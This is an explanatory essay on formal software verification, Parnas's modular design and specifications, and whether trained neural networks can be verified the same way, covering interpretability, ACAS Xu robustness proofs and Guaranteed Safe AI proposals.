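# Designed modules and specifications in software verification, and whether trained neural networks have a substitute

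## What verifying a program means, and the argument about neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its specification, which is somebody's statement of what the program must do. Without a specification, there is nothing to prove. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) defines formal verification as deriving a proof of a formal property against a formal model of a program running in a given environment. Engineers have verified compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code this way, and some people who want proofs about trained neural networks find this encouraging. How encouraging it should be depends on how the software proofs were made, so it helps to look at one first.

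### Testing and proving

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a tester only ever sees a vanishing share of them. *AI for software engineering* (2025) contrasts the "partial hints" that tests give with a successful verification, which is certain within the limits of the theory and the tools. The same work has some arithmetic on why this matters for big programs. If each module is correct with probability 99.9%, a program of a thousand modules is correct with probability 37%, and one of five thousand with probability under 1%. (This treats errors as independent, which real errors probably aren't, but the trend is clear enough.)

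A proof about a program works on its states, where a state is the value of every variable at a given moment. The computer scientist Tony Hoare published a method for such proofs in 1969. It uses Hoare triples, written {P} S {Q}, which mean that if P is true of the state before the code S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true of the state afterwards. P is called the precondition and Q the postcondition. For example, the triple {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is true. The rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition. For Q to hold after x := e, Q with e in place of x must hold before it. In the example, "x = 5" becomes "x + 1 = 5", which simplifies to the precondition, "x = 4".

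Loops are harder. Take one that adds up the n numbers in an array a, whose positions run from 0 to n − 1:

```
s, i := 0, 0
while i < n:
    s, i := s + a[i], i + 1
```

The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = a[0] + … + a[n−1]. Stepping through the passes would settle the matter for any one n, but n can be anything, so the proof needs a statement that stays true however many passes have gone by. That is a loop invariant, a property that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here it is:

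0 ≤ i ≤ n, and s = a[0] + … + a[i−1]

where the sum counts as 0 if i = 0. At the start i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds and the test i < n succeeds. The body puts s + a[i] in place of s and i + 1 in place of i, so by the assignment rule two things must already be true: 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n, which follows from 0 ≤ i < n because these are whole numbers, and s + a[i] = a[0] + … + a[i], which is the old equation with a[i] added to both sides. So every pass preserves the invariant. The loop stops when i < n fails, that is, when i ≥ n. The invariant also gives i ≤ n, hence i = n, and with n in place of i the invariant's equation is the postcondition. The loop does stop, because n − i is a whole number that drops by one each pass and never goes below zero.

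Changing < to <= breaks the middle step of the proof. The loop then makes a pass with i = n, which reads the nonexistent element a[n] and leaves i = n + 1, violating the invariant. In a language without bounds checks, that read may land on a memory cell that happens to hold 0, in which case the sum is correct and the tests pass. The proof also has a limitation. It assumes s is an unbounded integer, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around when the sum is large enough, so the theorem doesn't describe the program that actually runs.

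The three lines contain neither the invariant nor the postcondition, so somebody had to think of both. Tools can guess invariants as easy as this one, but *Neuro-Formal Verification* describes today's mature systems, including Dafny, Lean and Isabelle, as varying mixes of automatic solvers and proof structure that the user supplies.

Once the triple is proved, anyone proving something about a larger program that contains the loop can use the loop's precondition and postcondition and ignore its code. If {P} S {R} and {R} T {Q} both hold, then so does {P} S; T {Q}. The two proofs share only the intermediate statement R, which somebody again had to choose.

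### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, which a computer evaluates in stages called layers. A basic layer takes a vector x and computes h = σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix, b is a vector and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of W and b are called weights and are fixed once training ends, while the entries of h, called activations, change with the input.

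Nobody picks the weights by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into making them: an architecture f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights; a dataset; an objective L(θ) that measures performance on the data; and a learning rule. The rule in its plainest form is gradient descent. Starting from random weights, the computer repeats

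θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where the gradient ∇L(θ) points the way in which L, the error, rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step taken against it. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in this process is hidden, since anyone running it can record every weight, activation and gradient. The trouble, in their view, is complexity rather than opacity.

The transformer is the architecture behind today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. Attention heads add information from other positions in the text. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chris Olah, 2023) describes one kind, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. Other layers,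 much like the basic one above, work on each position separately. Finally, the network converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation vector with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length 1, and the amount of v in an activation h is the dot product v·h. If h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the amount is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A subspace contains every sum of multiples of a few chosen directions, so two directions give a plane. Projecting h onto a subspace keeps the part of h that lies inside it and drops the rest.

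Directions matter because a network often seems to represent a property of its input, called a feature, along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron (one coordinate of h). In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah gives curve detectors and car detectors as examples of features and admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. A network may also represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition.

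### Reverse engineering a whole network

Mechanistic interpretability is the analysis of a trained network's weights and activations to learn how the network computes its outputs. *Mechanistic?* (2024) credits the term to Olah and traces its first public use to a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. The first explicit definition followed in 2021 and compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

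Olah compares a trained neural network to a compiled program, with the weights corresponding to the binary, the architecture to the processor, the activations to memory and the features to variables. A software team writes a design document and then source code, which a compiler turns into the binary. The makers of a network write down a training objective, and optimisation produces the weights with nothing like source code in between. Interpretability is meant to supply that missing stage, and it has worked on small parts of networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, researchers found neurons that detect curves, and they checked their account by rewriting the whole curve circuit from scratch. A car detector in the same network responds to windows above and wheels below.

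Olah draws on software again to explain why this might work for an entire network. A program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by tabulating what it does. A reverse engineer can study the code instead, because it is a short description of all that behaviour, and a network's weights are a finite description too. There may be hundreds of billions of weights, but compiled operating systems are also large, and people have often managed to understand them eventually. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, but that the task may still be possible.

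*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's most ambitious goal, which is to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Olah's reason for wanting this, given in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), is that safety calls for claims that cover every input, such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually deals in averages over a distribution. He suggests that a complete set of features might give an analyst something to enumerate over, but calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Not everyone in the field shares the goal. Simon and colleagues report a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions.

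The more ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems* (2023) by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, takes verified software as its model. It would run an AI's inference as code open to formal verification instead of as a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are far better at learning, but that once training has found a good algorithm, traditional software can run it just as efficiently. Someone must first extract the algorithm from the network, and mechanistic interpretability is one of their routes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) borrows less from the study of programs. It models interpretation on abstract interpretation, a technique that approximates a program's behaviour to make analysis feasible, and requires each step of the recovered algorithm to stay close to what the matching neurons and layers compute.

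### The argument that the precedent does not carry over

The objection runs as follows. An interface here is everything that other parts of a system may rely on about a given part.

1. People verify large programs only part by part, across interfaces with stated specifications.
2. People wrote those interfaces and specifications. They did not find them in finished code.
3. A trained network contains no written interfaces or specifications.
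4. Nothing that anyone recovers from a trained network afterwards does the same work.

Therefore the success of software verification is no evidence that people can verify trained networks in the same way.

The argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for different purposes. It supports only the conclusion that the record with software is not a reason to expect that networks can be verified. They might still be verifiable for other reasons.

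Premise 1 is close to common knowledge among formal-methods researchers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) refers to the community's many decades of experience in breaking proofs about ordinary code into parts, and its own example is divided in the same way. A car drives along a road 6 metres wide, a crosswind pushes it sideways, and a small neural network, the controller, corrects its course. One proof uses an ordinary mathematical model of the car to show that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, the sensor errs by at most 0.25, and the controller satisfies one condition. The condition is that |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 metres of the centre. A separate proof shows that the trained network meets this condition. The first proof would hold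 unchanged for any other controller that met it.

The clearest support for premise 2 comes from Omohundro, an advocate of verification. Critics often cite the halting problem, the theorem that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. In the discussion under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify programs in general, because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". He meant this as a reason for confidence. Another participant described the practice as carefully annotating one's code with lemmas, contracts and assumptions that build up to a proof. Neither claims that usable interfaces never come out of finished code, and that half of the premise comes from the reconstruction of the argument.

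Premise 3 is the most widely supported. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," and that no human wrote the blueprint for how they perform a task. A software laboratory's summary of its own research, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), says that ordinary software has modules with clear roles, while a trained network is one dense block of weights that "has none of that". Olah's point about missing source code is the same observation. The premise concerns the inside of the network, though. People do write the architecture, which fixes how many numbers pass from one layer to the next, but not what those numbers have to mean. They can also write conditions on the network from outside, as in the car example. Even for such conditions,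 *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses the more cautious word "properties", rather than "specifications", for what researchers prove about networks.

Nobody quoted here asserts premise 4 outright. Daggitt and colleagues come nearest, writing that the modular reasoning at which interactive proof assistants excel is ill suited to neural networks, which are "non-interpretable" and "semantically non-compositional". By their count, the largest network verified purely in such an assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised automatic solvers had verified networks with millions. But their claim is about networks as training leaves them, and premise 4 also covers anything interpretability might later find. The premise is that none of those findings will give a proof something to use in place of a part of the network, on every input the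 precondition allows, as the pre- and postcondition did for the summing loop.

Many people would deny premise 3. The laboratory that states it so bluntly also reports splitting a trained classifier into one module per class, then reusing and swapping the modules without retraining while matching the original's accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and they hold that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture fails. Olah would probably object to the emphasis on modules. He grants that a program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables seems "terrifying" to him. In his view, features make understanding a network possible, and modularity then makes it easier. An analyst who had all the features could read each weight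 on its own, as a connection between two of them.

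## Modules, interfaces and information hiding

To prove a program correct part by part, one must first decide where the parts begin and end. A module here means a part that people can build, understand and replace knowing only the interfaces of the other parts. Many ways of dividing a program don't produce such modules. The classic demonstration is a small worked example in David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972).

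### One program, two designs

The program produces a keyword index, which libraries used so that readers could find a title by any word in it. It reads lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the titles "Dead Sea" and "Red Sea crossing" it would print:

```
crossing Red Sea
Dead Sea
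Red Sea crossing
Sea crossing Red
Sea Dead
```

A reader who looks under "Sea" finds both titles. Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but he treated it as if it were a large project for several teams.

One of his designs follows the order of processing, so "the flowchart design" is a fair name for it. It has five modules:

- Input reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word. It also keeps an index of the address where each line starts.
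- Circular Shift builds a table with one entry per shift, giving the number of the original line and the address of the shift's first character.
- Alphabetizing produces a table in the same format, but sorted.
- Output prints the index, using the sorted table and the stored lines.
- Master Control runs the other four in turn, and may also handle errors and allocate memory.

The other design, which he preferred, has six:

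- Line Storage holds the text. Other modules reach it only by calling functions such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r.
- Input reads the lines and calls Line Storage to store them.
- Circular Shifter offers similar functions for the shifts, as though a second store held all of them. It may keep the shifts in a table or work out each character on demand, and its callers can't tell which.
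- Alphabetizer offers ITH(i), the number of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order.
- Output prints the index.
- Master Control does much the same job as before.

Both designs work, and both give each team a small, manageable program to write. They differ in what happens when somebody changes their mind. Parnas listed five decisions that people might well want to revisit:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected, flowchart design | Modules affected, preferred design |
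|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 (Input) | 1 (Input) |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | all | 1 (Line Storage) |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | all | 1 (Line Storage) |
| Keeping a table of shifts instead of the shifts themselves | 3 (Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output) | 1 (Circular Shifter) |
| Sorting everything once, before output begins | at least 2 (Alphabetizing, Output) | 1 (Alphabetizer) |

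Parnas gave no count for the flowchart design in the last row, writing only that the change would be difficult because Output needs a finished table. The count "All" is his, though it is hard to see why Master Control would have to change unless it allocates the memory.

Parnas's criterion, called information hiding, is to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of them from the rest. He thought starting from a flowchart had been good enough for programs of 5,000 to 10,000 instructions, but not for larger ones. In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, Parnas (2002) describes teaching the principle and warning against flowcharts to students who still started from one an hour later.

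Cunningham's *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas* quotes Parnas and two co-authors, who define the interface between two programs as the assumptions that each programmer needs to make about the other program to demonstrate that their own is correct. An interface in this sense is more than a list of function names, and its definition already includes the idea of proof.

Parnas's *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1971), the technical report that preceded the 1972 article, gives a formal example. With n shifts to sort, the function ITH must meet two conditions: every number from 1 to n must equal ITH(k) for some k, and shift ITH(i) must never come after shift ITH(i+1) alphabetically. Suppose Output prints shifts ITH(1) through ITH(n) in sequence. Each shift then appears exactly once, because n values cover n numbers, and the second condition ensures that the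 shifts are in alphabetical order. This argument about the listing is complete, and it doesn't depend on when or how the sorting happens.

There is some evidence that information hiding works in practice, but it comes from toy programs. In a course he taught, Parnas split a project into five modules and aimed for four quite different versions of each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. He tested 25 random combinations, and they eventually ran. The students didn't know which combinations he would pick, so they couldn't rely on anything outside the interfaces. *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, by Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, later valued the keyword-index designs with a financial technique that puts a price on being able to change a decision later, and its results agreed with his.

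The evidence from large systems is thinner. Parnas, Clements and Weiss, in *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, applied information hiding to the flight software of a military aircraft, the A-7E. They found they would need hundreds of modules, and had to write a guide to help maintainers find the right one. They called their conclusions tentative because they did not yet have a running program. They had also looked for a sizeable product that used information hiding consistently and found none. They thought the existing flight program, which had a good reputation, was best understood as one big module. People wrote that program, so human authorship isn't enough to produce modules unless someone designs for them.

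### Four things that "modular" can mean

A part is separable if removing or damaging it harms one function but not others. Alphabetizing is separable in the flowchart design. Its table has the same format as Circular Shift's, so Output could run on Circular Shift's unsorted table and still print every shift, but not in alphabetical order.

A part is encapsulated if the rest of the system affects it, and depends on it, only through its interface. Alphabetizing is not encapsulated, because its code reads the packed characters straight from memory and stops working if anyone changes the packing. Line Storage in the preferred design is encapsulated, but it is not separable, because nothing else in the program works without it.

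Parnas drew nearly the same distinction. If the parts of a program depend on one another in only one direction, people can remove the upper levels and still have something useful. He held that this property and a "clean" decomposition are both desirable but independent. So if an experimenter disables part of a system and sees a single ability disappear, this is evidence that the part is separable, but not yet that it is encapsulated.

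"Modular" can also mean merely that a system contains dense clusters, groups of parts that interact a lot with each other and little with the rest. If one counts calls between modules, the flowchart design looks like the more modular of the two! Control passes between its modules fairly rarely, whereas the preferred design switches modules constantly, because fetching a character takes a function call. What ties the flowchart modules together is a shared assumption about memory layout, which generates no calls at all. (Counting shared data as well would catch this case, but only because the assumption happens to be about data.)

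A step in a flowchart is something a program does at a certain time. Circular Shift is a step in the flowchart design, since it runs after Input and before Alphabetizing. In the preferred design, sorting may not be a separate step, because Alphabetizer could find each entry only as Output requests it. The layers of a neural network are steps. The architecture shows their order, but that order is no evidence that any one decision is confined to a single layer.

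The A-7E documents made similar distinctions. Parnas and colleagues separately described the modules, the "uses" structure (which determines what subsets of the software can run on their own), and the processes active at run time. They saw no simple relation between modules and processes.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the idea of a dense cluster a mathematical form. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, after several hours the temperature within each room is nearly uniform, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

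Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. It is large within a room, small between neighbouring cubicles in different rooms, and zero where two cubicles share no wall. The building is nearly decomposable if every rate between rooms is below some small number ε.

Suppose a building has two rooms with two cubicles each, and a single wall joins one cubicle of each room. Within a room, each cubicle warms or cools by 1 degree per hour for every degree of difference between them. Through the wall between the rooms, the rate is only 0.01. The difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks at a rate of about 2 per hour, because both temperatures change, and falls by nearly two-thirds every half hour. The gap between the two rooms' average temperatures shrinks at only about 0.01 per hour, so the same proportional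 fall takes 100 hours. For most of that time, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Herbert Simon stated the general result as two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

This simplification doesn't require a designer, so it could plausibly appear in a system that nobody planned. It is weaker than information hiding because near-decomposability concerns how strongly the parts influence each other while the system runs, not what else would have to change if somebody replaced a part. The packing of characters shows how much these can differ.

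Near-decomposability is also approximate. A little heat has only a small effect, but one bit in a program can decide which branch runs, so the weakest interaction may be the one that determines what the program does. A proof can tolerate a weak interaction if there is a bound on its effect that holds for every input, as there was for sensor error in the proof about the car in a crosswind. A low average interaction measured on a sample of inputs doesn't provide such a bound.

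Herbert Simon asked whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, but he didn't settle the question. Researchers who find modules in a trained network should probably consider whether they are missing the parts that aren't modular.

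### Leaks

Even careful designers build unnecessary assumptions into their designs. Parnas identified a design error in his own example. The interface of Circular Shifter fixed the order of the shifts, which needlessly ruled out a version that produces them already sorted. In his 2002 essay he described another flaw, which only one person had noticed. Every module relied on the data being strings of strings. Sorting would be much faster if the program first sorted the individual words and replaced each with a number, but that would require changing more than one module.

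Some modules have to reveal information that the design otherwise hides. The A-7E software had to report faults in the aircraft's computer, and useful fault reports reveal facts about the hardware. Any program that used those reports might need revision if the Navy replaced the computer. The team marked such modules as restricted and limited their use. Proofs involving these modules need extra assumptions, but those assumptions are written down.

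Users of a module can come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised. In *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (1971), Parnas argued that the real connections between modules are the assumptions they make about each other. In a comment on a 2016 blog summary of the paper, a developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, gave an example. Hadoop's file system let several threads of a program safely write to the same output stream, although the Java documentation didn't require this. HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop, had come to rely on it. When Hadoop added encryption, the new stream lacked this property and HBase broke. The maintainers decided that applications now expected the property, so they documented it and patched the encryption code. The developer admitted that the team doesn't know everything that other code relies on,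 and mostly finds out when users complain.

This somewhat weakens premise 2, which denies that people found their interfaces in finished code. By the definition above, thread safety became part of the interface as soon as HBase depended on it for correctness, and the Hadoop team discovered this in finished code. Still, proving HBase correct would have required somebody to state the assumption before the release. The premise can be revised to say that people have to write down every assumption a proof uses, whether they invented it or discovered it.

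Parnas argued that good programmers use whatever they know, so designers should withhold information that programmers shouldn't use. When a blogger wondered whether Parnas would still call it harmful to show source code to other teams, Parnas replied in the comments that he would. Gradient descent resembles an extreme version of his good programmer, because nothing in the plain update rule stops one part of a network from coming to depend on any detail of another, as long as the dependence lowers the error.

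### Whether the executable has modules

Parnas also wrote that his two designs could conceivably be identical after assembly, the step that converts the programmers' code into machine instructions. This possibility complicates any comparison with neural networks.

In the preferred design, Alphabetizer compares shifts by calling Circular Shifter, which calls Line Storage, and these calls slow the program down. Parnas therefore suggested a tool that replaces each call to a function with the function's instructions. Compilers now do this routinely, and it is known as inlining. After inlining, the sorting code unpacks characters directly from memory, as it does in the flowchart design. Someone who tested the executable would correctly conclude that nothing in it encapsulates the packing. Programmers still have the benefit of encapsulation because they edit Line Storage in the source code and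 recompile. Parnas considered the two systems "substantially different even if identical in the runnable representation", so on his view modules belong to the description that people work with.

If Olah is right to compare the weights to a compiled binary, premise 3 is unremarkable as a claim about the weights alone, because even a modular program's optimised binary may lack written interfaces and specifications. The premise is significant only if it also covers everything that accompanies the weights. A program's binary exists alongside its source code and documentation, and a compiler connects the source to the binary. Parnas wanted tools to keep the different representations together with a mapping between them. A proof about source code applies to the binary only through such a mapping, so the compiler must preserve the source's meaning. Training involves no source code whose meaning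 it could preserve.

The remark counts both for and against premise 2. If one binary fits two designs, nobody can tell from the binary alone which design its makers had in mind, and this supports the claim that interfaces come from people. But a proof doesn't require the makers' design. Any division would do, as long as its interfaces are true of the binary and strong enough to support the proof. Someone with only the keyword-index binary could in principle write down the two conditions on ITH, work out which instructions compute it, and prove that they meet the conditions.

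So the lack of an original design doesn't by itself show that this kind of proof is impossible for a network. That depends on premise 4 and on whether anyone can supply a usable division afterwards. If somebody compiled the keyword-index binary from a program with a good division, the stranger is guaranteed that such a division exists, an advantage that someone studying a network lacks.

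## Specifications and where they come from

Anyone who knows what an alphabetical index is can write down the two conditions on ITH without seeing any code, and a program that breaks them is wrong. A specification is a standard of this kind, one that a program can fail to meet. "The program returns whatever it returns" is not a specification, and neither is a postcondition that is always true. A part of a system is specified if somebody has stated what it must do without reference to how it works. A statement copied from the code can't reveal bugs, because the code would satisfy it even where the code is wrong.

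### Full, partial and reference specifications

Suppose a function takes a list a of numbers and should return them sorted, as a list b. An obvious postcondition is that b is in order:

b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can meet this condition by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. The specification must also require b to be a permutation of a, meaning it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. If the number of repetitions didn't have to match, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

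Together the two conditions allow exactly one correct result for every input, so they form a full functional specification. They don't limit running time, however. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one also satisfies them, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

A partial specification covers only some of what people want from a program. The best-known example is memory safety, which requires that a program never read or write memory outside the objects it has allocated. The summing loop with <= breaks this rule when it reads a[n]. The same definition applies to every program in a language, so nobody has to work out what a particular program is for. This makes memory safety easy to specify but also weak, since the sorter that returns an empty list is memory-safe.

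Sometimes the easiest specification to write is another program. A slow, simple sorting program can serve as a reference implementation, and a faster one must give the same output for every input. But the reference also fixes details nobody cares about. When sorting customer records by surname, for example, the reference puts two customers called Smith in some order, and a fast program that reverses them fails. Parnas made a similar mistake when he fixed the order of the shifts in Circular Shifter.

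*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well AI systems write formal specifications, describes these two kinds of error as failures of soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if every program that meets it does what people meant, and complete if every program that does what people meant meets it. "In order" by itself is unsound, and the reference that fixes the order of the Smiths is incomplete.

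### Old doubts about proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and that nobody would do this for a long, tedious proof about a program. The usual reply is that a computer can check such a proof, so people only have to trust a small checker. This is a good reply to the objection about proofs, but it doesn't address the paper's other point, that requirements start out informal. The step from informal requirements to a formal statement is itself informal, and no checker can check it.

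Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes how an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 after detecting the rising Moon. The designers had apparently not allowed for the Moon, so a proof that the software met their specification might well have succeeded. Smith argued that a program and its specification both rest on a model of the world. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that the model fits the world.

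James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that proofs apply to abstract algorithms, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and only observation can establish how it will behave. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest that he had misrepresented what verification is for. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly that Fetzer had described the ordinary gap between mathematics and its applications.

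Barwise's reply seems right to me as an answer to Fetzer, but it doesn't dispose of Smith.

Engineers can test hardware and write down their assumptions about it, such as the bounds on wind and sensor error in the proof about the car in a crosswind. But that proof doesn't address ice on the road, and checking it, however thoroughly, would not reveal the omission. The problem is milder for software that operates only on symbols. A specification for sorting describes the list in memory itself, and much the same is true for a compiler or a cipher.

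### Formulas that exist for networks

The property that researchers most often prove about image classifiers is local robustness. Let f give a score to every label, let x be one particular picture, and let ε be a small number. Then f is robust at x if

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. The formula means that changing every pixel a little cannot change the label.

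Robustness is a partial property, so a useless classifier can satisfy it. A classifier that labels everything "cat" is robust at every picture, for every ε. It is also unreasonable to require robustness everywhere, because a chain of pictures connects a picture of a cat to one of a dog, each within ε of the one before. If the label never changed from one picture to the next, the cat and the dog would get the same label.

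The ACAS Xu networks come closer to having a real specification. They belong to an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, and Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of them in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. Each of the 45 small networks takes the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the unmanned aircraft's, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Four are weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the fifth is "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary.

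One property is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice is never "clear of conflict":

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest

One specification for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks satisfy this specification, though a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it too.

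These networks also had a reference implementation, the lookup table of over two gigabytes that they replaced. But they only approximate the table, so they would almost certainly all fail a specification that required identical output.

### Where nobody has a formula

A person can describe a dangerous situation in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but a camera supplies brightness values. To specify "recognises a pedestrian", somebody would need a formula P(x) that is true of exactly those pixel arrays x that show a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could presumably run it as the detector, and people train networks for this task because nobody has one. Labelled photographs are tests rather than a specification, because they give the right answer only for those photographs.

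Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that safety requirements for vehicles concern objects and their positions, not pixels. They propose an explicit interface between the perception network and the planning software. When the network detects a pedestrian, the interface would report the detection along with the supporting evidence, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions under which the report is reliable. Engineers could then prove properties of the planning software, though whether a pedestrian is really there would remain an empirical question.

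Rules about advice are even harder to specify, because the standard itself is in dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, so the formula would need a very detailed model of both. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. "Harm" is also vague, and reasonable people disagree about edge cases. The paper describes similar problems with a rule against lying. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly notes that "be honest" is a good value but does not settle what to do in every case, such as when honesty conflicts with warmth.

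### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee could hold even if nobody understood how the network works internally.

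"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans want in all contexts. The ACAS Xu property fits level 3, which covers hand-written formulas for narrow properties. At level 4, the formula may contain neural components that stand for human concepts. A rule for a car could then use a trained network as the predicate P(x), "x is a pedestrian", but every mistake the network makes about pedestrians would carry over into the proof.

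The LessWrong post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects, much as Smith did, that proofs are about symbols and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and give three replies:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
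- An AI can only be very dangerous if its complicated plans work reliably, and in that case accurate world models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The first reply works only if ε is small and reliably estimated. Even an error rate of one in a million per step reduces the guarantee to 37% over a million steps. A reliable estimate of ε for the radar in Greenland would have had to account for the Moon. The second reply shows at most that an accurate model can exist, perhaps inside a network that nobody can read. A safety proof also has to cover every possible plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The third reply is correct, but it leaves open whether people can write down the assumptions well enough for a proof.

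### What AI laboratories have written down

The laboratories do publish standards for their models in ordinary language. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", which sounds like Parnas. A programmer who calls ITH can rely on its two conditions, but OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic grants that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but expects them to work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes cases.

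Models can fail these standards. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found that compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. They gave the grader a short rubric for each prompt. They write that the Model Spec should in theory have been enough, but that the rubrics made the grading more accurate.

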